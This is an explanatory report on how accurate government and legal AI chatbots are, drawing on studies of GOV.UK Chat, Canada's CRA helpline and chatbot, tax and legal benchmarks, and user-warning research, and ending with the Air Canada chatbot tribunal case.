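Partial answers of this kind seem to be common. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), answers that assessors mark as inaccurate often address only some aspects of the question.

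Other studies suggest that LLMs rarely point out missing facts unless prompted. *LexPilot* (2026) tested three advanced models on Chinese civil cases as laypeople describe them, with essential details missing. The models told the user that details were missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time, and in 34% to 41% of cases they simply predicted the verdict.

*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) reported better results with US tax problems. In one problem, Alice earned $39,212 and owed $6,621 in tax. The researchers deleted her income and told the models to return no figure if they could not determine the answer. Across 78 such problems, the six models correctly declined between 27% and 92% of the time. The weakest on this measure, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, answered $0 in 47% of cases, which could easily lead a taxpayer to believe they owed nothing.

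The two results are less contradictory than they look. Sadowski and Chudziak gave their models an explicit way to decline, and a missing income is an obvious gap because nobody can calculate income tax without it. The pensioner's question has no such obvious gap, because comparing its figure with the threshold in the guidance yields an answer.

Contradictory facts were harder still for the models. Across 108 problems with contradictions, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately, the four most accurate models ignored the conflict and gave the answer to the original version 63% to 76% of the time. People describing their taxes to a tax agency will sometimes contradict themselves too, and a figure stated confidently would not alert them to the mistake.

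*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 general-purpose models and had four attorneys review a sample of the conversations. One of the attorneys' main complaints was that the chatbots did not ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, the chatbots learned too little about users' situations and goals, and some of the resulting suggestions would have made migrants more visible to officials seeking to deport them.

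### The wrong passage

Semantic search finds passages that resemble the question, but the passage that decides a legal question may not resemble it. *Legal-DC* (2026), a test of RAG on legal documents, describes a search that returned material about purchases and missed the provision linking ownership to a duty to register. When a question had several conditions, the search could also return passages that met only some of them. The LLM might then write a fluent answer from irrelevant text.

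Systems can miss the relevant provision even in a single, fairly short statute. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) tested systems on Ontario's residential tenancy law. For three of the 27 questions (about 11%), the section that governed the answer was not among the ten passages retrieved. With so few questions, the true rate could be quite different. Systems also sometimes cited the right section without the subsection that mattered, and in tenancy law a subsection can contain the exception.

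Similarity search also does not reliably separate current pages from outdated ones. If an agency's website has one page with last year's income threshold and another with this year's, the two may differ only in that number, and both will match the question equally well. The Government Digital Service therefore filters and re-ranks GOV.UK pages to favour current ones, though it acknowledges that its search still has some edge cases. A page can also go out of date without anyone noticing. One official told Blank and Osofsky that it was easier to update guidance after an active change in the law than when the guidance had gradually become outdated.

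Chatbots can do worse without search. In *L-MARS* (2025), a model answering from memory got only 30% of a set of questions on recent law right. It used dollar amounts from earlier tax years and built step-by-step justifications around them. This is a good reason to use RAG, but a search can find the right subject and still miss the answer. The study's search system retrieved a general discussion of a new rule for settling share trades, but not the date the rule took effect.

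A chatbot can also get the law wrong by correctly stating a rule from the wrong jurisdiction. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the language of a question influenced which country's rules a model assumed, and that the model could choose the wrong country in an otherwise plausible answer. Naming the law does not always help. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models scored around 90% on the European Union's data protection law but between 29% and 46% on Saudi Arabia's, and it made little difference whether the question was in English or Arabic. The researchers attributed the gap to how much of each law the models had seen in training.

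An official chatbot can still describe the wrong jurisdiction's law, although it has less to guess because it works for one government. GOV.UK serves the whole United Kingdom, but Scotland has its own housing law. A tenant in Glasgow who asks about eviction without saying where she lives could get an accurate account of the English rules, which do not apply to her.

Outsiders often cannot tell which part of a system failed. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax, the tax on an asset's rise in value, would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot wrongly said no. British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so someone who bought a second home for £150,000 and gave it away when it was worth £250,000 could owe tax on the £100,000 gain. The search may have found the rule for gifts between spouses, which do not usually trigger the tax, or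 the LLM may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the right page.

### The wrong conclusion

An LLM can contradict the passage it cites. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, describes an answer about solicitor-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. The retrieved document stated that privilege prevented a certain disclosure, but the answer cited it to support the opposite conclusion. The MyCity chatbot may have made the same kind of error in its answer about tips, which cited the city's own information.

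Other wrong conclusions go beyond the source text. In another Canadian example, the passage gave an estate's executor or administrator the power to bring legal actions on the estate's behalf. The LLM concluded that no one else could, which may be true but was not in the text. *LEGO* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found cases in which a system retrieved the right provision but drew the wrong conclusion from it. It also found that systems mishandled exceptions, where one additional fact reverses the result.

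Citations therefore do not guarantee a correct answer. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), an earlier evaluation found that commercial legal research tools using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some of these tools were advertised as free of hallucinations.

LLMs can also give different answers to an identical question, as the MyCity chatbot did on housing vouchers. Part of the reason is deliberate randomness in choosing the next word, which designers control with a setting called temperature. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) set the temperature to zero, which makes a model as predictable as possible. They then asked leading models of the time which side should win in 500 questions from real court cases. The models still sometimes chose different sides when asked the same question again.

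Those were hard cases on which lawyers had disagreed, and the models are now old. Ordinary tax questions should produce steadier answers, but some variation remains. When Sadowski and Chudziak ran their four most accurate models three times on tax problems with no missing or contradictory facts, each model's answers differed between runs in 3% to 14% of cases.

### What a stronger model can fix

Wrong conclusions are the errors most likely to become rarer as models improve. GPT-3 made clear reasoning errors on a collection of US tax problems. When Sadowski and Chudziak tested recent models on problems from the same collection, GPT-5 mini came within 10% of the correct figure 97% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 30% and 18% of the time, perhaps because the test made them give a number without working through the problem first. So an agency's choice of settings can matter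 as much as its choice of model. The rate of false citations, however, did not fall steadily across eight generations of ChatGPT models in a study cited by *Commit or Abstain?*.

A stronger LLM can correct some retrieval failures, for example by detecting that a passage covers last year's rules and searching again, but it cannot quote a page that the search never returns. More powerful search software may not help either. In the Ontario test, it found the governing section for 23 of the 27 questions, one fewer than the simpler version.

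When facts are missing, models fail less because they can't detect the problem than because they don't check for it. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked their four most accurate models to check the contradictory tax problems instead of solving them, the models spotted 75% to 83% of the conflicts that they had mostly ignored before. Making models larger does not seem to make them check. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reviews research that found larger models were barely better at declining to answer, and that training models to reason step by step made them decline 24% less often on average.

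Developers have also been training models to refuse less. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 gave far more legal advice than Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released when its published principles still treated legal advice as a hazard. The more readily a model answers, the more it needs to ask questions first, because even a very capable model cannot account for a pensioner's rental income unless she mentions it.

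Gaps in the source text are the hardest flaws for a model to correct. A strong LLM may well have learned the rule on athletic scholarships in training, but the instructions of a chatbot like GOV.UK Chat limit it to the official pages. That limit is sensible, because what a model learned in training can also include outdated tax figures. But it means someone at the agency has to find the missing exception and add it to the page. Where courts disagree, as they have over MBA costs, the most accurate guidance an agency can give is that the law is unsettled.

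## How often are the answers wrong, and are human helplines better?

Published accuracy rates for government chatbots range from 33% to almost 97%. Rates for staff on Canada's tax helpline alone range from 17% to 98%. Much of this variation comes from which questions the assessors chose and what they counted as accurate. None of these assessments put the same large set of questions to both helpline staff and a modern official chatbot, so any comparison is rough.

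### What Canada's auditors found

Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, tested the CRA's helpline and chatbot. Between February and May 2025, her auditors made 167 calls to the agency's contact centres and asked general questions about tax and benefits. They also assessed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 for each subject area, and separated general questions from questions about the caller's own account.

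| Area | Test calls: accurate | Test calls: complete | Real calls, general questions: accurate | Real calls, account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

Agents did far better on real callers' general questions than on the auditors' questions, perhaps because the auditors asked harder ones. But only about a fifth of the agency's calls are general, so the percentages for real callers' general questions are probably based on around ten calls per area. In the test calls about benefits, at least 23% of the answers were accurate but incomplete.

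The auditors tested Charlie, the CRA's scripted chatbot at the time, with only six questions, two from each area. It answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools, which the auditors did not name, answered five of the six correctly.

Six questions are too few to establish much. The uncertainty in a percentage from a small sample is commonly shown with a 95% Wilson interval, which runs from about 10% to 70% for Charlie's two right answers out of six. Charlie could therefore have been very poor or fairly good. For the public tools' five out of six, the interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If Charlie and the public tools were equally accurate and got seven answers right between them, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The intervals also assume that the six questions were drawn at random from those taxpayers ask, but the auditors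 picked them.

The choice of questions probably worsened Charlie's result. Hogan told MPs that the agency had given it only general information on personal income tax, so it struggled with business questions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. The audit also does not separate false answers from failures to answer, although the two do different amounts of harm.

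A week after publishing the audit, Hogan said that Charlie's 33% was "a little more accurate than reaching an agent" with a question about personal taxes, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station. Global News' *CRA says AI will help boost call centre accuracy for taxpayers* (2025) reported that taxpayers were more likely to get an accurate response from the chatbot than from an agent.

The audit doesn't support that ranking. The agents' 17% covers individual taxes only, while Charlie's 33% covers all three areas. If the three areas count equally for the agents too, their average is 42%, higher than Charlie's. Neither ranking is very reliable, because one of the two was tested on only six questions.

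### The agency's reply

The Canada Revenue Agency told MPs in October 2025 that it accepted the audit's findings, though it said that 167 calls was a small sample. Its officials described all 167 as enquiries from individuals. But in November the agency stated in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* that only 50 of the calls were general enquiries from individuals, and that the 17% figure applied to those.

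Fifty calls is a small sample, but large enough to rule out good performance on those questions. If the calls are independent, the 95% interval around 17% runs from about 9% to 30%.

The agency's better objection, which is correct, is that the 17% does not describe its calls as a whole, because about 80% of them concern the caller's own account. If agents answered 17% of general questions and 93% of account questions accurately, their overall accuracy on individual taxes would be about 78%. But a general chatbot cannot answer account questions, so it should be compared with staff on general questions.

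The agency's own figures for its staff are much higher. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026), its evaluators score more than 100,000 recorded calls a year against a checklist, and team leaders do not assess their own teams. The agency's *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* gives 2025 accuracy rates of 94% for general enquiries (42,062 evaluations) and 91% for account enquiries (122,554 evaluations). It is odd that general enquiries scored higher, since the agency had explained the audit's results in November by saying that they were inherently more challenging.

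Hogan's auditors rechecked 51 of the agency's call evaluations and found the evaluators too generous. For business taxes, the evaluators had rated every call accurate and complete, while the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and only half of them complete. One evaluator marked a call as accurate after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

Generous marking explains only part of the difference. The recheck lowered the accuracy rates by ten percentage points at most, and the gap between 94% and 17% is 77 points. The auditors' questions were probably harder than the usual ones, or their standard was stricter. The agency could find out which by having its evaluators score the recordings of the auditors' calls.

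A helpline's accuracy also depends on what its managers reward. At the CRA, accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while handling calls quickly and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. The auditors also found that even when an evaluator noticed that an agent had misinformed a caller, the agency did nothing to correct the error. New York City likewise never told users which of its chatbot's answers had been wrong.

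### Charlie's replacement and a second Canadian chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency told Parliament that the November 2025 generative version of Charlie was "approximately 90%" accurate in tests before release, compared with an earlier "accuracy threshold" of 70% (Nardi, 2025, *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*). If the old Charlie was 70% accurate, the audit, in which it answered two of six questions correctly, understated its accuracy, which is quite possible with so few questions.

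The agency told Parliament that it could not determine exactly how many questions the new chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. That is true of an exact count, but a random sample would give a good estimate. If staff checked 1,000 transcripts and found 90% accurate, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The agency already reviews 100 times that many phone calls.

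The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot answered more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the agency's news release *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). The release gives no accuracy rate, but if the chatbot was as accurate as in its pre-release tests (90%), about 66,000 of those answers were inaccurate.

The Canadian government has published more about AI Answers, the separate service that it tested on general government web pages. According to Canada.ca, its accuracy rate was 94% in the first trial (800 answers checked), 95% in the second (994) and 96.7% in the third (1,155), which ended in January 2026. With samples this large, the margins of error are small. Departments' own experts did most of the scoring, though software scored 174 of the answers in the third trial. Answers to later questions in a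 session were slightly more likely to contain an error.

In the second trial, assessors found errors in 5% of the answers but rated only 80.5% as fully correct and useful. The success rate is therefore 95% or about 80%, depending on the standard.

### GOV.UK Chat and the tax specialists

The Government Digital Service says the accuracy of Britain's GOV.UK Chat has risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, which means 10% of answers are still inaccurate. It credits the improvement to its data scientists and better AI models. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, but the figures don't show how much of the scoring each did. The team reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from its web pilot and the answers to 1,338 questions from its later app pilot.

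The assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an incomplete answer usually fails. Suppose a parent asks whether she can get help with childcare costs and when she has to apply. If the chatbot explains who is eligible but leaves out the deadline, she could miss out even though every sentence may be true. It makes sense to count this answer as a failure, because she also has no way of knowing that something is missing.

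Because of this strict standard, GOV.UK Chat's 90% is not necessarily worse than the 96.7% for AI Answers. The closer comparison may be the Canadian share of fully correct and useful answers, which was 80.5% when last reported. A single strict rate does not distinguish false answers from partial ones. The Government Digital Service lists factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate evaluation criteria, so it could publish a rate for each. The rate also leaves out questions that the chatbot does not answer. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, so if 90% of these answers are accurate, about 79% of questions within its scope get an accurate answer.

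LITRG, the low-income tax group, independently tested the chatbot in May 2026 with common tax questions, such as who must file a tax return and who is exempt from the new digital record-keeping rules. When asked whether £5,000 in bank interest meant filing a return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other circumstances might still require a return. It wrongly said that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, and its answer about the winter fuel payment was only partly right.

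LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax seemed lower than 90%, but it did not publish a rate and cautioned that its sample covered only tax and was much smaller than the government's. Three published examples are too few to establish an error rate. They also do not contradict the official 90% figure, which is an average across all topics. If a fifth of questions were about tax and the chatbot answered 70% of those and 95% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy would be 90%.

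The tax specialists may also have used a different standard. They judged the answer about the house against tax law, while the Government Digital Service checks answers against its own web pages. The government could best settle the matter by publishing accuracy rates by topic and having outside specialists check a sample.

### An independent benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, led work on one about government services. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK. They then tested 11 models, most of them on 7,355 questions and the ChatGPT models on 500.

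The models had to answer from memory, without searching GOV.UK, so the results show how general chatbots might perform and not how an official one does. Software split each answer into separate claims, and another LLM judged which of the claims the reference answer supported. The score combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference answer supports.
- Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1.

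The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For example, a reference answer might contain five facts, and a model might make eight claims, four of them supported. Precision is then 0.5 (4/8), recall is 0.8 (4/5) and the score is about 0.62. A model therefore loses marks for unsupported claims and for omissions.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but a minority of answers were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96, so at least half of its answers were nearly perfect, but its average was only 0.81. Its average would be about the same if 85% of its answers scored 0.96 and the rest scored zero. The real scores were surely more varied, but they included many failures. The models almost never declined to answer, so users would have had little warning of which answers were bad.

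These scores are not accuracy rates, and the judge may have been lenient. It was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 under test. ChatGPT 5.2 made about 14 more claims per answer than the reference answers contained, yet its median score implies that the judge usually found over 90% of its claims supported. The researchers checked 100 outputs by hand from various stages of the process and reported that the judge agreed well with people. They also warn that their reference answers will go out of date as policies change. Newer models have since overtaken most of those tested.

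When Majithia and colleagues showed the models three sample answers to imitate, six of the models wrote shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower. This is relevant to official chatbots because their designers usually want short answers, which are easier to read but leave less room for important conditions.

### Why one accuracy rate is not enough

An accuracy rate counts every wrong answer equally, however serious the consequences. In tests by the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B produced the false claim that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could send someone to court unnecessarily. GPT-OSS-20B produced the false claim that people qualify for Guardian's Allowance only if the child has died. The benefit is for people raising a child whose parents have died, so the error could put off someone entitled to regular payments.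 Each of these errors would count the same as giving the wrong opening hours for an office, which might cost someone a bus fare.

A rough estimate of the harm needs four numbers:

**Expected harm = questions answered × error rate × share who act on the wrong answer × average loss to those who act**

The calculation works best when it is done separately for each kind of question and the results are then added up. In an invented example, an agency's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year and gets 5,000 wrong, so its accuracy rate is 95%.

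| Kind of question | Questions answered | Error rate | Wrong answers | Share who act | Average loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours and contacts | 80,000 | 5% | 4,000 | 50% | $5 | $10,000 |
| Filing deadlines | 15,000 | 4% | 600 | 40% | $100 | $24,000 |
| Benefit eligibility | 5,000 | 8% | 400 | 30% | $2,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | | | $274,000 |

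Wrong answers about benefit eligibility make up only 8% of the errors but cause 88% of the harm. If the agency halved its errors on office hours, its accuracy would rise from 95% to 97%, but it would prevent only $5,000 of harm. If it halved its errors on benefit eligibility instead, accuracy would rise only to 95.2%, but it would prevent $120,000 of harm. An agency that manages its chatbot by overall accuracy therefore has a reason to fix the errors on office hours first, even though fixing those on benefit eligibility would prevent more harm.

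The formula counts only the loss to the person who asked, so it would leave out the harm to a family turned away by a landlord whom New York's chatbot had misinformed about housing vouchers. Losing the right to stay in a country has no obvious monetary value. An average can also hide a few ruinous losses among many small ones. Agencies could at least estimate the first two numbers from their own records by sorting questions by topic and checking a random sample of answers on each topic.

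The same calculation can compare a chatbot with a helpline if it includes the people who get no answer. In 2024–25, the CRA sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering the caller an agent. For those callers, the alternative to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time was a recorded menu, the agency's website or a guess. Accuracy rates leave out people who get no answer, but someone who misses a benefit because nobody picked up the phone loses as much as someone who misses it because a chatbot misinformed them.

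## Do people act on the answers, and do warnings help?

The harm from a wrong answer depends partly on how many people act on it. No published study appears to have measured this for users of a live official chatbot. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, DiSalvo and colleagues, 2025) used survey data and 16 interviews to examine a US city's 311 chatbot. It found that citizens had trouble with interpretation and transparency, but it was not designed to count how many people followed a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on AI tools that organisations offer to customers, patients and citizens, and found few direct studies in real settings. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants lose nothing by being wrong.

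Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Someone can doubt an answer and still rely on it because checking would take too long. A warning that makes people more doubtful may therefore not prevent any harm.

### Why people believe an official answer

People trust a government chatbot partly because of the name on it. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that users in tests took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. Some believed the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought errors could come only from mistakes in their own questions, or that they would spot any error. In an earlier trial, the Government Digital Service found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they associated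 GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care.

*AI chatbots in public services* (2024), by the British research company the Behavioural Insights Team, reports the largest relevant experiment. In November 2023, the team asked about 5,000 UK adults to answer questions about a rent increase and a child's constipation. About a fifth had only a government web page, and the rest could also use a chatbot. Of those without a chatbot, 46% agreed that AI was trustworthy, compared with 53% to 59% of those with one, depending on its design. In a separate article, the team gave the overall figures as 56% without a chatbot and 63% with one, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though both versions show an increase.

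People who had a chatbot also answered the questions slightly less accurately, although the team reviewed the conversations and found no wrong information. The team suspected that the chatbot had distracted people from a short, clear page. Because the chatbot was right, the trial could not measure how many people would follow a wrong answer.

The first line of an answer measurably affects what readers conclude. In *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, Cauble (2026) reports the full results of her survey of 2,191 US adults, which included the case of the man escaping wildfire smoke. Other participants read about a woman who won a refrigerator in a raffle and had it sent to a friend. She owes tax on its value. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant opens its answer with "The prize or award is taxable" and adds only later that people who refuse a prize owe nothing. An IRS publication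 has the same information but gives the point about refusing a prize more prominence. Of those who read the publication, 43% wrongly concluded that she owed no tax, compared with 29% of those who saw the tool's answer.

A blunt first line misleads people when it does not fit their situation. In another of Cauble's scenarios, an aspiring model replaces her teeth with artificial ones to improve her appearance, which is not a deductible expense. The tool answered that artificial teeth are "a qualified deductible expense" and did not mention the rule on cosmetic procedures. Of the people who saw that answer, 91% thought she could deduct the cost, compared with 47% of those who read the publication, which includes the cosmetic rule.

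In the survey, people who saw the tool's answers were no more confident than readers of the publications, and in one scenario they were less confident. Cauble had expected the tool's questions to make people surer of its answers, because a user who has answered many questions might assume that the tool has weighed every relevant fact. However, respondents saw screenshots of someone else's session, and a taxpayer who has entered her own details may react differently.

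People's confidence did not indicate whether they had understood the law. Depending on the group, 53% to 75% of those who had probably misunderstood it were very or extremely confident, compared with 53% to 76% of those who had probably understood it.

### How often people open the sources

Most people do not open the links that come with an AI answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult trivia questions along with answers from a fictional AI model, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw four answers with links to sources. Of the participants, 189 (61%) never opened a link, while 45 (15%) opened a link for all four answers.

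The links still reduced errors somewhat. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation, 78% of participants agreed with it without links and 68% with links. When it explained its wrong answer, the figures were 83% and 77%. Official chatbots usually explain their answers, so the second comparison is closer to real use. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so some participants would have made the same mistakes unaided.

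Links can also reassure people who never open them. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made the AI more credible. When GOV.UK Chat's designers tested its list of source pages, they noticed that users treated the list as a sign of trustworthiness.

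People click even less in everyday searches. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. When a search brought up one of Google's AI summaries, people clicked a source inside it only about 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Many of those searches were presumably trivial, and someone asking about a visa may take more care. But in Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 students who were told to judge whether chatbots' answers were accurate still rarely clicked. The highest rate for any of the nine chatbots was about 12%, though 12 students are too few to give a reliable rate.

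Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants' own habits best predicted whether they checked, and people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to consult other sources. Knowing more about chatbots did not lead people to check more often, but it helped them reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. A government chatbot's official name raises trust, so it probably also makes people less likely to check.

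The Government Digital Service analysed 4,764 user journeys in its web pilot of GOV.UK Chat and reported that users liked being able to check answers at the source. It did not report how many of them did so, although it could measure this directly.

### Whether warnings change what people do

In the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, one chatbot opened with a message about how the team had programmed it and the limits of AI advice. Another used the same full-page format without that message. In both groups, 59% of people agreed that AI was trustworthy. With more than 900 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the warning may have had a small effect on trust but not a large one.

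Studies of reliance are no more encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, though they are among the easiest for an organisation to adopt. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily with the standard notice that it can make mistakes as without it. Spearing and colleagues found that measures drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

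A warning might even backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes a participant who felt more confident in an AI answer because the disclaimer made the system seem aware of its limitations. The study had only 52 participants, so it cannot show how common this reaction is. It found no significant difference between disclaimers in small print, in bold or in a banner, but its measure was poor. People who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.1 out of 5, almost as high as people who saw one.

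More specific warnings look more promising. In a study also covered by the review, Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them spot its errors in three kinds of task. A chatbot answering the pensioner's question about winter fuel payments could warn her to add up all her taxable income. She would then know what to check, which she would not learn from a notice that AI can make mistakes.

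The Government Digital Service has published the most detailed account of an agency trying to make its warnings work. A short text on GOV.UK Chat's start page was not effective enough, and neither was a separate page that users saw before starting. The designers then put the warnings into a series of timed messages and made users choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". After several rounds of redesign, just under 80% of research participants understood that the tool could give inaccurate information. That was much higher than in earlier tests, although those tests used a differently worded question. The agency did not report whether the participants who understood the warning checked more answers.

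According to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), the designers condensed the web version's three introductory messages into one for the phone app, and one of the app's three opening screens tells users that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. The *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* give a milder warning than the test results justify. They say answers may be unreliable "in some exceptional cases", but the government's own assessors rate one answer in ten as inaccurate.

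### A disclaimer few taxpayers could understand

Every answer from the Interactive Tax Assistant carries a notice that begins "This does not constitute written advice in response to a specific written request" and cites section 6404(f) of the tax code. Cauble explains in *Disclaimers* that the law automatically cancels certain penalties when a taxpayer relied on wrong written advice from the IRS, and that the notice means the tool's answers do not qualify. Few taxpayers could work that out. The notice also does not warn them of other losses, such as paying for a degree because the tool said the cost was deductible.

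The IRS has a clearer warning on its tool for the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The notice there says that the agency "makes no guarantees about the accuracy of this estimate". Other guidance, including the publication on medical expenses, has no disclaimer. Cauble suspects that this inconsistency is not deliberate. She argues that because disclaimers are so common, people may take the absence of one as a sign that they can rely on what they read.

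Her survey suggests that the tool's notice achieves little. Participants judged whether a taxpayer who had followed misleading guidance would escape a penalty or get extra time to correct the return. Some groups saw the tool's answer with its notice, while others read a publication with no disclaimer.

| Scenario | Relief expected | Tool, with notice | Publication, no disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
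| Raffle prize | No penalty | 36% | 43% |
| Artificial teeth | No penalty | 49% | 48% |
| Teeth whitening | Extra time | 56% | 49% |
| Trip to escape smoke | Extra time | 48% | 60% |

Across the four scenarios, about 47% of participants who saw the notice expected relief, compared with about 50% of those who saw no disclaimer. The comparison is imperfect because the tool and the publications differ in other ways. For example, participants learned that the taxpayer using the tool had saved a printable record of its answer, which may have made relief seem more likely. But if the notice had much effect on expectations, the gap should have been larger and more consistent.

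A few respondents did mention the notice. One thought it cleared the IRS of any responsibility, and another thought the taxpayer deserved extra time despite it. A third asked, "If they're not responsible for the advice they provide what's the point?"

### Are warnings worth having?

The case for warnings is that they are easy to add and help some people. Users expect them, according to the Government Digital Service, and a minority will open the source every time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages. It would also be misleading to offer a tool with a known error rate without warning users.

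The main objection to the warning is that people use GOV.UK Chat to avoid reading long guidance, and checking the answers means reading it anyway. If one answer in ten is inaccurate and reading the linked page takes five minutes, a user who checks everything will spend an average of 50 minutes for each inaccurate answer. Even then, the user may miss the error, because the linked page may omit the same exception as the answer. A general warning doesn't help users choose which answers to check, so it is reasonable for them to stop checking.

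In the "Human review" entry of its record for GOV.UK Chat, DSIT leaves the review to users, whom it encourages to verify answers on the linked pages. That is a weak form of review. Warnings are worth keeping for the people who heed them, but on this evidence an agency should assume that most users will not check.

### Who is hurt most

Leigh Osofsky argues in the UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) that people who cannot afford a lawyer or tax preparer are the most likely to use automated guidance and the least able to recognise its errors. The point about recognising errors is plausible, but the evidence on who uses the tools is mixed. In a 2017 IRS survey that Cauble cites, slightly over 40% of taxpayers with incomes below $20,000 said they were very likely to use the agency's website, compared with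 slightly over 60% of those above $50,000. Poorer taxpayers were more likely to phone or visit an office. Cauble notes that more than 110 IRS assistance centres have closed, so they may not keep that choice.

Formal education gave little protection in Cauble's survey. The tool's answer about artificial teeth misled 90% of graduates and 92% of everyone else. On the raffle prize, 25% of graduates were wrong compared with 34% of others, but that gap could be due to chance. Careful reading does not help much when the answer leaves out the exception, and an adviser who already knows about it helps more. The survey cannot show how people with poor literacy would fare, because its participants were better educated than the US population and had all signed up to take surveys online.

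Checking the source is harder for people with limited English, because the page may be in a language they read poorly. Translated pages can also be unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, found that the non-English parts of the IRS website had outdated and inaccurate information about who must file a tax return. Someone who checked a chatbot's answer there could have found a second wrong answer. A deadline probably also makes people less likely to check, but none of these experiments tested people under one.

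The same wrong answer can also cost some people more than others. A taxpayer who wrongly claims a deduction on a chatbot's advice will usually have to repay the tax she saved only if an audit uncovers the mistake, and some groups are audited more than others. The IRS audited 1% of 2017 returns that claimed the earned income tax credit and 0.3% of those that did not. A recent study cited by Cauble estimated that Black taxpayers face audit rates 2.9 to 4.7 times those of other taxpayers.

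## What did the tribunal decide in the Air Canada chatbot case?

On 14 February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay its customer Jake Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had misdescribed the rules for a discount. Moffatt proved a financial loss from following the chatbot, whereas no user of New York's chatbot is publicly known to have lost money that way. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote the nine-page ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from documents without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

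### The 90-day answer

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the reply, customers who "have already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by filling in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt kept a screenshot.

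The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page on the same website, headed "Bereavement travel", that contradicted the reply. The policy on that page did not allow customers to request the discount after completing their travel.

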